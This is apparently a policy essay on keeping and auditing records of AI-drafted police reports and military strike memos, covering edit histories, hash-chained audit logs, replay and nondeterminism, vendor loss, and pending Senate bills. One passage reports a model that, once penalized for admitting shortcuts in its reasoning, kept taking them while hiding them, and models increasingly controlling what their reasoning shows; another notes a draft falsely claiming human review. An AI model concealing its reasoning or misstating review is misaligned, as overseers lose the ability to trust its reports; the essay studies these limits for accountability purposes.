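An edit history with no changes is poor evidence that the officer checked the draft carelessly, because the officer may have played the whole recording and found nothing to correct.

Draft One makes this harder to judge because Axon advises officers to add details before generating a draft, so that it will need fewer revisions. The system records that they added something, but not what they typed or said. A conscientious officer who supplied ten facts and got back an accurate draft therefore leaves much the same file as one who typed a word and signed without reading.

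A heavily changed draft isn't good evidence of care either, as Officer B's version shows. Axon lets agencies require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before submitting it. On a simple word count, Officer A's correction would fall short of the 10% requirement, while Officer B's restyling would meet the 30% one. Moving or deleting words counts as a change. An officer who must change 20% of an accurate draft has to alter good text, and the easiest way is to reorder some sentences. Where an agency enforces such a rule, its edit histories are mostly evidence that officers obeyed it.

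Medical researchers face the same difficulty with software that drafts doctors' replies to patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which found 35 studies of such drafts, clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit them before sending. The usual measure of these changes is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It shows reasonably well how much of a draft was kept, but it gives every word the same weight, so it can't distinguish a corrected dose from a friendlier greeting.

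Individual examples are more informative than the totals. In one from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the physician kept the software's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second, which suggests that the physician read both and fixed the one that needed it. In another, the physician cut a 103-word draft to 59 words. Before anyone had looked at that draft, the software had ended it with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message. If the physician had sent it unchanged, the patient would have received a false assurance.

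Another way to test reviewers is to plant errors in the drafts. Draft One can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and it blocks the report until the officer removes them. This should catch an officer who doesn't read the draft at all, but it is a weak test of whether the officer would notice a believable error. A doctor told California legislators about one such error, in which an AI tool recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard.

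Believable planted errors would make a much better test, but in live work some of them would end up in real reports. An agency could instead plant them in training exercises and count how many the reviewers corrected. The edit history would then be strong evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, because the agency would know which words were wrong. Axon's saved drafts don't help with its own squirrel test because they don't include the planted sentences, which the software adds after generating the draft.

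Comparing drafts with final reports is also more useful across many reports. If one officer signed 200 drafts in a row without a change while colleagues on the same shift corrected one in five, a supervisor would have good reason to check some of the 200 against the recordings. The officer might just have had simpler incidents, but without the drafts the supervisor wouldn't know to check.

Comparing an AI draft with the final police report cannot reveal a fact missing from both. If the model didn't mention a license plate reader and the officer didn't add it, the comparison would not show the omission. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union warns that a company selling police both surveillance equipment and a drafting tool could have its AI leave out the equipment's part in an arrest, or describe it favorably. The warning is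 about incentives and does not report that a company has done this. A similar risk could arise in the military if the same contractor supplied the software that flags a building and the model that writes the case for striking it. An investigator would need the sources the model retrieved to find what was left out.

### What would work for a military staff

SB 524 relies on people outside the police to use what it preserves. A defense lawyer has a strong reason to ask for the draft, and she can question the officer who signed the report and argue in open court over how it differs from the draft. Axon's default acknowledgment has the officer declare that he is willing to testify to the report's accuracy.

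The family in the warehouse would have nothing comparable, and no one would ever read most first drafts of strike memos. A command that adopted the California rule would do well to assign someone to read them, for example by having an inspector compare a sample of drafts and signed memos every few months. Outside groups couldn't do this for the command, as EFF did with the police, because they couldn't obtain the documents.

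Classified sources also make drafts harder to store. A police report usually describes an event that the department's own cameras recorded, but a model's first draft of a strike memo might include details from a closely held intelligence report. The analyst would then remove those details so that more people could read the memo. If the command filed the draft beside the signed version, the whole folder would need the draft's stricter protection. The command could instead keep the draft on the more restricted network and put only a reference to it in the folder.

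The number of authors matters even more. A police report normally has one author, who was there and can check the draft against his own memory. Nobody who worked on the warehouse memo had seen the building. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander all handled the text, and comparing the first draft with the signed page would show their changes mixed together. A staff would therefore need the provision for identifying who made each change, which California's legislators removed.

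The retention rule would transfer easily. It requires an agency to keep the draft for as long as it keeps the signed document, so nobody has to decide whether a particular draft is worth keeping. Federal rules often let an agency discard a draft that nobody circulated, so a command would have to impose this requirement by its own order. The order should also require the tool to save drafts from the first day, because Axon's retention setting is off until an administrator turns it on, and an investigator can't recover a draft that the software never stored.

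## Whether a logged AI exchange can be reconstructed later

A command that saves every prompt and draft may still have to convince an investigator years later that nobody has altered them. The investigator may also want to rerun a prompt to see whether the model writes paragraphs like the one on file. Existing methods make alterations fairly easy to detect. Rerunning the prompt is harder, and it is impossible if the command has lost access to the model.

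### A log that includes approvals

When an AI system causes harm, its owner often can't work out which version was running or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and e-mail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes collecting that evidence in a single log.

Software writes most of the log entries. It records when engineers train a model further on the organization's own data, the model's test results, when a version went into use, and any later change to its standing instructions, settings or search tools. It also logs details of each request and response. People write the entries about decisions, such as an approval to put a version into use, a waiver of a normal safeguard, or a formal statement that testing is complete. In each one, they name the person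 responsible and give the reason, the scope and any conditions.

The approvals apply to the system, not to individual answers. For the warehouse memo, the log would record who allowed this model onto the targeting network and which test results they relied on, but it wouldn't automatically record the commander's approval of the memo. The design does call for linking a model's outputs to the decisions they influence, so a command could log the commander's signature as another event.

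The three computer scientists, all at Brown University, built a small open-source program to demonstrate the idea. One part attached to a common training tool and recorded each stage of training. Another, placed in front of a web server, recorded requests and responses. A third prompted an official for a name and a reason, then wrote the approval into the same log. The demonstration showed that engineers can add such a log with a few lines of code. The sample log came from the program's own example components, so it is not evidence that investigators at a real organization would find one useful, a question the paper leaves to later studies.

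To protect privacy and save space, the demonstration stores a hash (a short code calculated from the text) of each request and response, with at most a short preview. This would be a problem in a strike investigation, because an investigator who has only the hash can confirm that someone else's copy of the prompt is genuine but can't read the prompt from it. A command would have to keep the full text as well, perhaps on a more restricted network. The hashes could then go into a log that more people are cleared to check, since a hash reveals almost nothing about a text unless the text is short enough to guess.

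### How a hash chain works

Ojewale and colleagues link the entries in a hash chain to make tampering visible. The software calculates each entry's code from that entry's contents and the code of the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so the demonstration uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the earlier code. The table shows three entries from the warehouse case, with invented four-character codes standing in for the system's real 64-character ones.

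| Entry | Contents | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model returns a draft that includes the survey's age | GENESIS | 4f1a |
| 2 | Model returns a shorter draft that leaves it out | 4f1a | b93c |
| 3 | Commander signs the memo | b93c | 07de |

The code b93c depends on entry 2 and on 4f1a, so it also depends indirectly on entry 1. The last code, 07de, depends on all three entries.

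If someone later removes the survey's age from entry 1, a checking program that recalculates the entry's code will no longer get 4f1a and will report a mismatch. If the person also replaces 4f1a with the new code, entry 1 passes the check, but entry 2 fails because it still lists 4f1a as the previous code. Deleting entry 2 would also be detected, because entry 3 would then refer to a code that no longer appears in the log.

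The program does not detect the deletion of entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Someone who controls the whole file can also rewrite entry 1 and recalculate every later code, since calculating a hash requires no secret. The paper's claim that checking the chain confirms that nobody has "altered or truncated" the log is therefore too strong for the simple version in the demonstration.

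The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest code where the command can't change it. The paper suggests digital signatures, outside timestamping services, or a log run by a neutral party. A command could also send its latest code to an outside inspector every night. If the inspector has 07de on file, the log must still contain an entry with that code, correctly calculated from everything before it. Someone could still rewrite the day's entries, but only before that night's code went out.

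A hash chain can't show an event that nobody logged. If the analyst had drafted the paragraph in a different chatbot and pasted it in, the targeting tool's log would be intact but contain nothing about the draft. This is a realistic worry, because one U.S. official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't admit to doing government work there, but other people will be tempted to.

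The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A tool with the wrong model name in its settings will log the wrong name every time. If a check fails, the investigator learns where the log changed but needs a backup to see what it said before.

If the software calculates the codes from the full text, a military command breaks the chain when it lawfully destroys an old draft under a records schedule. The software can avoid this by first hashing the draft and putting only that hash in the chain, which then remains valid after the draft is deleted. The log still shows that a draft existed and when, which is more than an investigator usually has after a deletion.

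### What a replay needs

Replay means running a logged prompt again on the same model to see whether it gives the same output. The investigator needs more than the sentence the analyst typed:

- She needs the full prompt, including earlier turns in the conversation and the hidden system instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text. "Make it shorter" means nothing without the draft it refers to. A standing instruction to keep paragraphs under 40 words might also explain the missing date better than anything the analyst wrote.
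- She needs the retrieved text as it stood that day. Search tools often give the model extracts instead of whole reports, and an agency may have corrected a report since. Running the search again could also turn up newer reports that the model never had.
- She needs the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how the software chooses each word.
- If the model used other tools, such as a map search or a database query, she needs the results they returned, because the same query may give a different answer now.

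Ojewale and colleagues would log most of the settings, aiming to keep enough to understand a model's behavior rather than every low-level detail. That is sensible for most purposes, but an exact replay can fail because of details that few organizations would think to record.

### Repeating one prompt 1,000 times

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

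In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. A second run would therefore have matched any given earlier answer less than 8% of the time.

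All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

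A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers when it runs the model, which slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the text builds on that word. An analyst's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the system at that moment, which a log of her own session would not show.

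The researchers fixed this by rewriting the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. A later version of the fix, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. It also makes answers repeatable above temperature zero if the user sets a seed (the number that starts the software's random choices), so a log would have to include the seed.

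The fix has to be on when the analyst makes the original request. If an investigator turns it on later, the new answers will match one another but may not match the one in the file. The command would therefore have to accept slower answers to every request in order to replay the few that someone later questions. Waiting 14 seconds instead of 10 seems acceptable for a targeting tool, but a similar delay would be harder to justify for a general chatbot with more than a million users in a department short of computing power.

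Even then, the equipment has to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can also significantly change the answers. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, because a small difference early on can change the reasoning that follows. A paragraph as short as the one in the warehouse memo might replay exactly if the model wrote it straight away, since 102 tokens is about 75 words. If the model first wrote several pages of reasoning, the two runs would have many more chances to diverge before the paragraph began.

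An exact match would be good evidence that the logged output is genuine, but a mismatch on an ordinary server would be very weak evidence of tampering. An investigator who didn't know this might accuse an honest staff.

She would do better to run the request many times and count how often the survey's age disappears. If it is missing from 900 of 1,000 shortened drafts, the model regularly drops it, and the fault probably affected other memos too. If it is missing from only eight, the staff was unlucky. She doesn't need 1,000 runs to find a common fault, since a model that omits the age 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. If the age survives 300 runs in a row, the true omission rate is probably below 1%. This method works even if the server returns different outputs for the same request, but it requires access to the same model.

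### When the model is no longer available

Vendors regularly retire old model versions. If the vendor doesn't release a model's weights (the numbers set during training), customers normally can't run it elsewhere after it's retired.

A command that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model with public weights. At two bytes per parameter, its file would take up 2 terabytes and cost $600 a year to store, at the $300 per terabyte assumed earlier for GenAI.mil. The command would also need to keep the software that runs the model and some compatible chips.

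A customer can also lose access to a model that its vendor still sells, as the Defense Department did with Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that the department would contract only for AI models it could put to "any lawful use", according to a March letter to him from Democratic senator Warren (2026). Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that President Trump's phase-out order and the supply chain risk designation followed in late February. On March 6 the department gave military leaders and contractors 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's tools from its systems.

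The military was using Anthropic products to support wartime operations in Iran in mid-March, when Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10 and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

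The department had planned to finish the last part by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean article based on BBC reporting. By October 5 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's story.

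On August 27 a federal judge in California found the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk illegal and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The vote was 2-1, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree.

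A win for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily bring Claude back. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Suppose the warehouse analyst used Claude through Maven in March and the relief agency complained in November. If the command kept a full log, the investigator could read the prompt, the three reports and both drafts. But she could no longer run the prompt on the department's own copy of Claude. She couldn't send classified reports to Anthropic's commercial service either, and that service wouldn't include Maven's search tool or hidden instructions. Running the prompt on ChatGPT or Grok wouldn't show her how Claude shortened the paragraph.

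The department doesn't appear to have announced any plan to keep a working copy of Claude for investigators. Future contracts could require vendors to keep each retired version available on a classified network for a few years, for investigations only. Vendors would charge for this, and one in a bitter dispute with the department might not cooperate. Michael wants several competing models in use because the leading model changes "every month" or even every week, so replacements are likely to be frequent even without a dispute.

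### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

A command could also save the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This might help an investigator explain the answer, perhaps through a line such as "the survey is old, but the user wants a short text". However, the reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the answer, and a reader can't tell when it has.

Google's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a training run in which engineers accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often, but it kept taking them and more often left the ones it took out of its reasoning.

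Other research suggests that written reasoning is becoming less complete as models improve. A November 2026 OpenAI study found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely follows improvements in their initial training. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

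The command should still keep the reasoning, because it takes little storage and can give an investigator leads. If the reasoning mentions the survey's age, she knows that the model found the date in the report before omitting it from the paragraph. If it doesn't, she has learned very little. The file should label the reasoning as model output so that nobody later reads it as a statement of reasons, as they might read a lawyer's note. Vendors sometimes provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence and should be labeled as a summary.

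The department should also be careful about how it uses saved reasoning. If it rejected models whose reasoning contained embarrassing admissions, vendors would have a motive to train their models not to make them, and the Google case suggests that the admitted behavior could continue anyway.

### What was exchanged and why the model answered as it did

A complete, intact log is strong evidence of what the analyst asked, which text the model received and what it wrote back, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that. Ojewale and colleagues say their own design offers traceability "but not causal explanation". Similarly, an edit history shows what people changed but not how carefully they read.

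Some of the reasons for an answer lie in the model's training, which no record of a single exchange covers. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that a model's parameters don't link back to the documents it learned from, so nobody can currently trace an answer to the training data routinely. If the model changed "found no civilian presence" to "no civilian presence was observed" because it had learned that phrasing from thousands of old reports, the log wouldn't show it. Researchers are studying the internal circuits that produce answers, but they generally need access to the weights, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

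If the investigator asked the model why it dropped the date, the model would probably give a fluent answer, but it would be generating a new explanation from the conversation she showed it. It has no memory of the original exchange, so its answer isn't comparable to a witness's account.

Experiments are a better way to investigate the cause. She could run the original prompt 100 times, then 100 times with one change, asking for "one paragraph assessing" the warehouse instead of "supporting a strike" on it. If the survey's age appeared in 20 of the first set of answers and 85 of the second, she would have good evidence that the one-sided request contributed to the omission. She could use the same method to test the effect of asking for a shorter version, or of moving the survey to the top of the retrieved reports. She would learn which of the staff's choices, all of which a command can change,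 made the omission more likely, though not how the model works internally.

Lawmakers who want a system's "decision logic" on file could get this kind of evidence from a staff, but not from the log alone. The staff would have to produce it while the model was still available. While it still had Claude, the department could have rerun the prompts behind its recent strike memos and saved the results. For 1,000 memos, 100 runs each would come to 100,000 prompts, less than a third of what GenAI.mil handled on an average day in its first months. Such a test would measure only the faults that testers had thought to look for. If engineers later discovered that the model also tended to confuse two similar place names, they could search the saved outputs for signs of it but could not run a new experiment.

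## Bills in Congress that would require records of AI-assisted targeting

In June 2026, a few months after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, several senators introduced bills on the military's use of AI. Three of the bills would require some record of how AI contributed to a use of force. None lists prompts, drafts or model versions as records to keep, so what they would require depends on how lawyers read a few general phrases. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar requirement in its draft of the annual defense bill, which had a better chance of becoming law than any of the separate bills.

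### The wording of the Senate bills

The three bills that would require records are Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act). A fourth bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would not require them, but the committee based most of its own text on it.

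| Bill | Records required | AI covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand (S. 4656) | Logs and retained records good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review | AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, among other high-risk uses | Applies "as appropriate to the application" |
| Kelly (S. 4682) | Target selection data, decision logic and human operator actions | Autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" | Applies "to the maximum extent practicable" |
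| Schiff (S. 4697) | The same three, with the accountable commander included | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets | Exempts systems that aren't weapon systems |
| Coons-Reed | None for targeting decisions | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Also exempts systems that aren't weapon systems |

Schiff's and Kelly's bills call, in almost the same words, for records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that would allow a review after an engagement. Kelly's bill limits the target selection data to what is "relevant" and calls for records only as far as practicable. A command could argue that full logs weren't practicable for a unit with a poor connection, but the argument would be weak at a headquarters, because text is cheap to store.

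The two bills also differ on what the later review is for. Under Kelly's bill, the reviewer checks whether the system let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the operational context. In the warehouse case, that should lead her to ask whether the commander knew the survey was two years old. The HALO Act calls for a review "of compliance" without specifying with what, though presumably it means the law of war and the bill's own requirements.

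Gillibrand's bill would have the defense secretary designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". Before the department put one into operation, a senior official would have to determine in writing that it met a list of requirements, including "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms". The official could not rank below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neither Kelly's bill nor Schiff's clearly requires a named official to sign off on the logging before the first strike when a tool only advises people.

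The provision in the Coons-Reed bill that comes closest to requiring records of AI-assisted targeting calls for collecting system data after operational testing and retesting the system when engineers change it. That data would help an engineer find out whether an update had damaged a safety feature, but it wouldn't show an investigator what an analyst had asked for on a particular day.

### The defense bill in December 2026

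Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy, every year since 1961. The separate bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the practical way to enact any of their provisions is to include them in the NDAA.

The Senate committee finished its draft on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require covered systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would require the department to set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill but includes substantial parts of Kelly's, presumably the source of the records duty. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and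 Oyer, 2026) also credits Kelly with adding the provision on human authority over lethal force. The Republican majority accepted the AI language into its base text, so the duty was no longer only a Democratic proposal.

The Arms Control Association's summary doesn't mention human operator actions, perhaps only because it is abbreviated. But the committee may have dropped those words, which are the part of Kelly's list that best covers prompts and edits.

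The House Armed Services Committee had a separate provision covering systems that support or recommend uses of force. That description fits the warehouse tool better than "weapon system" does, but whether the provision requires anyone to keep records is unconfirmed.

The House passed its version of the wider bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A week earlier, the Senate had failed to get the votes it needed to take up its version.

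On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page version of the NDAA, which Smith (2026) described as final in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. The bill was not yet law, and the two chambers still disagreed about how to pass it because the Senate wanted to combine it with many other measures, including one to keep the government funded past that Friday.

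It is unconfirmed whether the duty to keep records survived in the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The research and testing part would be one natural place for it, but no section title there mentions targeting records or human judgment over AI. The closest is a pilot program on data security for AI systems. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the duty, because Coons and Reed wrote their rules as an acquisition law, which would more naturally go in a later part of the bill.

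Outside groups had pressed for more than the committee drafts offered. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in how Congress's proposals would protect civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 bill to make sure the department met its legal obligations as it developed AI. A reviewer could hardly check whether it had done so without records of some kind, so it matters what the proposed wording would preserve.

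### Whether a drafting tool is part of a weapon system

The HALO Act covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Much of that phrase describes decision-support software. The planning tool that the Army's artillery brigade tested in 2025, for example, produced courses of action with prioritized targets. But to be covered, the software must also be an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and the bill defines both terms using "weapon system", which it leaves undefined.

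The bill could reasonably be read to cover a targeting platform. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank them. Software that does this and then passes approved targets to a missile battery could, together with the battery, count as one system. It is much harder to argue that the bill covers a chatbot that only writes a paragraph giving an analyst's reasons for a target she has already chosen, such as a warehouse.

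The HALO Act's design and recordkeeping requirements don't apply to systems that aren't weapon systems, or to those whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets without further human involvement. The second exception is odd, because a tool that only flags buildings can influence a strike as much as one that ranks them. Because of these exceptions, the bill probably wouldn't require anyone to log the warehouse exchange.

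Another part of the HALO Act would require the defense secretary to send Congress after-action reports twice a year on significant operational uses of any AI the department uses, with a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. The exceptions don't apply to this part. The department might therefore have to explain the warehouse strike to Congress even though the bill never required it to keep the log needed to do so.

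Kelly's bill avoids most of this problem by covering any "artificial intelligence capability", a term it leaves undefined. Read literally, the term includes GenAI.mil and even AI software used for routine administrative work. But several of the bill's requirements refer to "the weapon system", and the records are for reviewing an engagement, so a court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably limit the duty to AI that plays some part in the use of force. The warehouse tool would arguably still qualify, since the commander relied on its paragraph to approve a strike.

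Gillibrand's bill covers AI-assisted targeting most clearly. It designates AI used to support lethal targeting decisions as high-consequence, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". Using AI to condense three intelligence reports into one paragraph for a strike memo is close to intelligence fusion, and the designation doesn't depend on whether the software is a weapon.

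Her bill makes logging a condition of approval for operational deployment, but it doesn't clearly address tools already in use, such as Maven. It also relies on officials knowing how a tool will be used. If the department approved a chatbot for office work and an analyst used it for a strike memo, no senior official would have checked whether its logs were good enough for targeting.

The committee's draft may combine the broadest scope with one of the broadest exceptions. If it kept Kelly's term "artificial intelligence capability" and the Coons-Reed bill's exemption for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", it would be unclear whether the bill covered a drafting tool. The department could claim the exemption, but a critic could reply that a chatbot which answers one request at a time isn't an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, so the exemption doesn't apply.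 A sentence in the bill naming decision-support software would settle the question.

### What the three kinds of records would include

The table shows how the wording that Kelly and Schiff share would apply to the five parts of a fuller record if the law covers the analyst's tool.

| Part of the record | Phrase most likely to cover it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Human operator actions | Fairly well, if the log keeps the words as well as the time |
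| Retrieved sources | Target selection data | Well for the drone and informant reports, less clearly for the survey |
| Model identifier | Decision logic | Arguably |
| Superseded drafts | None | Only if a reviewer couldn't check compliance without them |
| Human changes | Human operator actions | Well for the analyst, poorly for the lawyer |

The survey is a difficult case because it didn't help anyone select the target, only addressing whether civilians lived there, so a command could say that it wasn't target selection data. But the stated purpose of the records is a good reason to include it, because a reviewer who wants to know whether the staff took feasible precautions needs the report on civilians more than the other two.

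A log could also record an operator's actions in too little detail to be much use. An entry such as "user submitted request, 14:02" omits the fact an investigator needs, that the user asked for a paragraph supporting a strike. The HALO Act's requirement that records be "sufficiently detailed" for a review favors keeping the full text of the request.

Neither bill defines "operator." The analyst who typed the request probably counts as one. The lawyer who softened the sentence about civilians never used the tool, so the bills may not require a record of his edit, even though the edit matters more to the investigator than most of what the analyst did.

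It is also unclear which commander the records would cover. The HALO Act includes the "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. For a system that every combatant command uses, that could be someone far above the officer who signed the warehouse memo. The file would then name a general who may not have known about the warehouse, and might not show what the commander who approved the strike had read.

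### Whether a language model has a decision logic

The phrase "decision logic" fits older software better than it fits language models. If a ship's gun is programmed to fire at any object that comes within two miles at more than 500 miles an hour, that rule is the decision logic. A reviewer can see exactly why the gun fired from a log of the rule and the measured distance and speed. A language model that shortens a paragraph has no such rule for whether to keep a survey's date.

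A contractor could try to comply by storing the model's weights, which no reviewer could read. That would be hard to defend, because Kelly's bill uses the same phrase in another requirement, that the system give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and oversee it. Nobody can oversee a system by looking at a trillion weights, so the phrase has to mean something that a trained person can follow.

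The model's written reasoning is easier to follow, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. If Congress made that reasoning the official record of the decision logic, reviewers would tend to trust it too much.

A more sensible reading would cover everything people chose when they set up the tool. That includes the model and its version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, and the rules for which documents the software searches and how many it passes to the model. Software can log all this automatically, and an investigator can understand it.

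The HALO Act's records duty could also be read much more narrowly. Elsewhere, the act requires officials to check a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" before development begins, when there is no system to log, so "logic" there refers to a feature of the design. A contractor could argue that "decision logic" in the records duty likewise means a design document, written once and filed for every strike. The duty seems to be about particular events, since it appears in a list with operator actions and calls for a review after an engagement, but the text doesn't rule out the narrower reading.

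The records might also fail to identify the model version. Under the Coons-Reed bill, an official's verification of a system would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". If a newer model counted as a variant, the department could replace the model behind a tool several times under one verification. The review file would show what officials originally approved, but identifying the model that wrote a particular paragraph about civilians would require a log of each exchange.

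One requirement in the HALO Act might have helped before the strike. Covered systems would have to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". A tool that did this properly would have warned the analyst that its only source on civilians was two years old. She might have ignored the warning, but if the log included it, an investigator would have known that she received it.

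### Who would keep the records, and for how long

None of the bills sets a retention period or names an office to hold the records. Kelly and Schiff attach the recordkeeping requirement to the AI system itself. That works while the system is running, but the department often replaces its AI tools, and the duty to keep records should not end when a contractor shuts down a server. The HALO Act's phrase "ongoing maintenance" suggests that the duty would continue, but the bill does not make clear who would be responsible.

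If the records must allow a review after an engagement, a command must keep them at least until a review could reasonably happen. For the warehouse, that would mean at least the several months it might take a relief agency to learn of the family and complain. The wording gives little guidance beyond that. California's rule for police reports is easier to follow, because an agency keeps the AI draft for as long as it keeps the signed report. Congress could similarly require commands to keep the records for as long as they keep the target file.

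"Post-engagement review" also leaves it unclear what should happen to records of strikes that never took place. The software would have to save every exchange at first, because nobody knows when an analyst uses it whether the commander will approve the strike. A command could then delete the material behind rejected targets, but a reviewer who sees only approved strikes can't tell how often commanders rejected the software's suggestions. Kelly's bill partly addresses this with an incident repository that would include cases where AI selected a target against a commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

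Even a vague duty to keep records could change how the existing rules apply. Under the National Archives memo of August 2026, whether AI material is a record depends partly on whether a legal obligation requires keeping it. An act of Congress that required records of operator actions would create that obligation. The command would also find it much harder to destroy a prompt as an intermediary record once the command's memo was signed. The government-wide schedule doesn't allow agencies to destroy material this way if they need it to meet legal obligations or to provide evidence of decision-making, and these bills would require the records for almost exactly that purpose.

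Someone also has to review the records. Kelly's bill would create a civilian harm office under the defense secretary to coordinate investigations, and Congress would get a classified briefing on the incident repository at least twice a year. The committee draft assigns much of the testing to the department's operational test office. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office may not have enough staff for the work.

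### Objections from people who want the military to use more AI

The committee's draft would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. People who share that aim have reason to worry about some of these provisions, but the requirement to keep records is among the least burdensome.

The most serious worry about the HALO Act is that it could force the military to shut down a targeting platform that works well, in the middle of a war, because its logs are incomplete. Within about a year of enactment, the defense secretary would have to review every covered system in use and tell Congress which ones complied. He would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system he couldn't confirm was compliant, and staff would go back to methods that might be slower and no better documented. The bill is also inconsistent on this point, because the plan for fixing such a system must include any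 justification for continuing to use it in the meantime. Congress could give the department a fixed period to fix missing logs and reserve immediate shutdown for faults that make a weapon dangerous.

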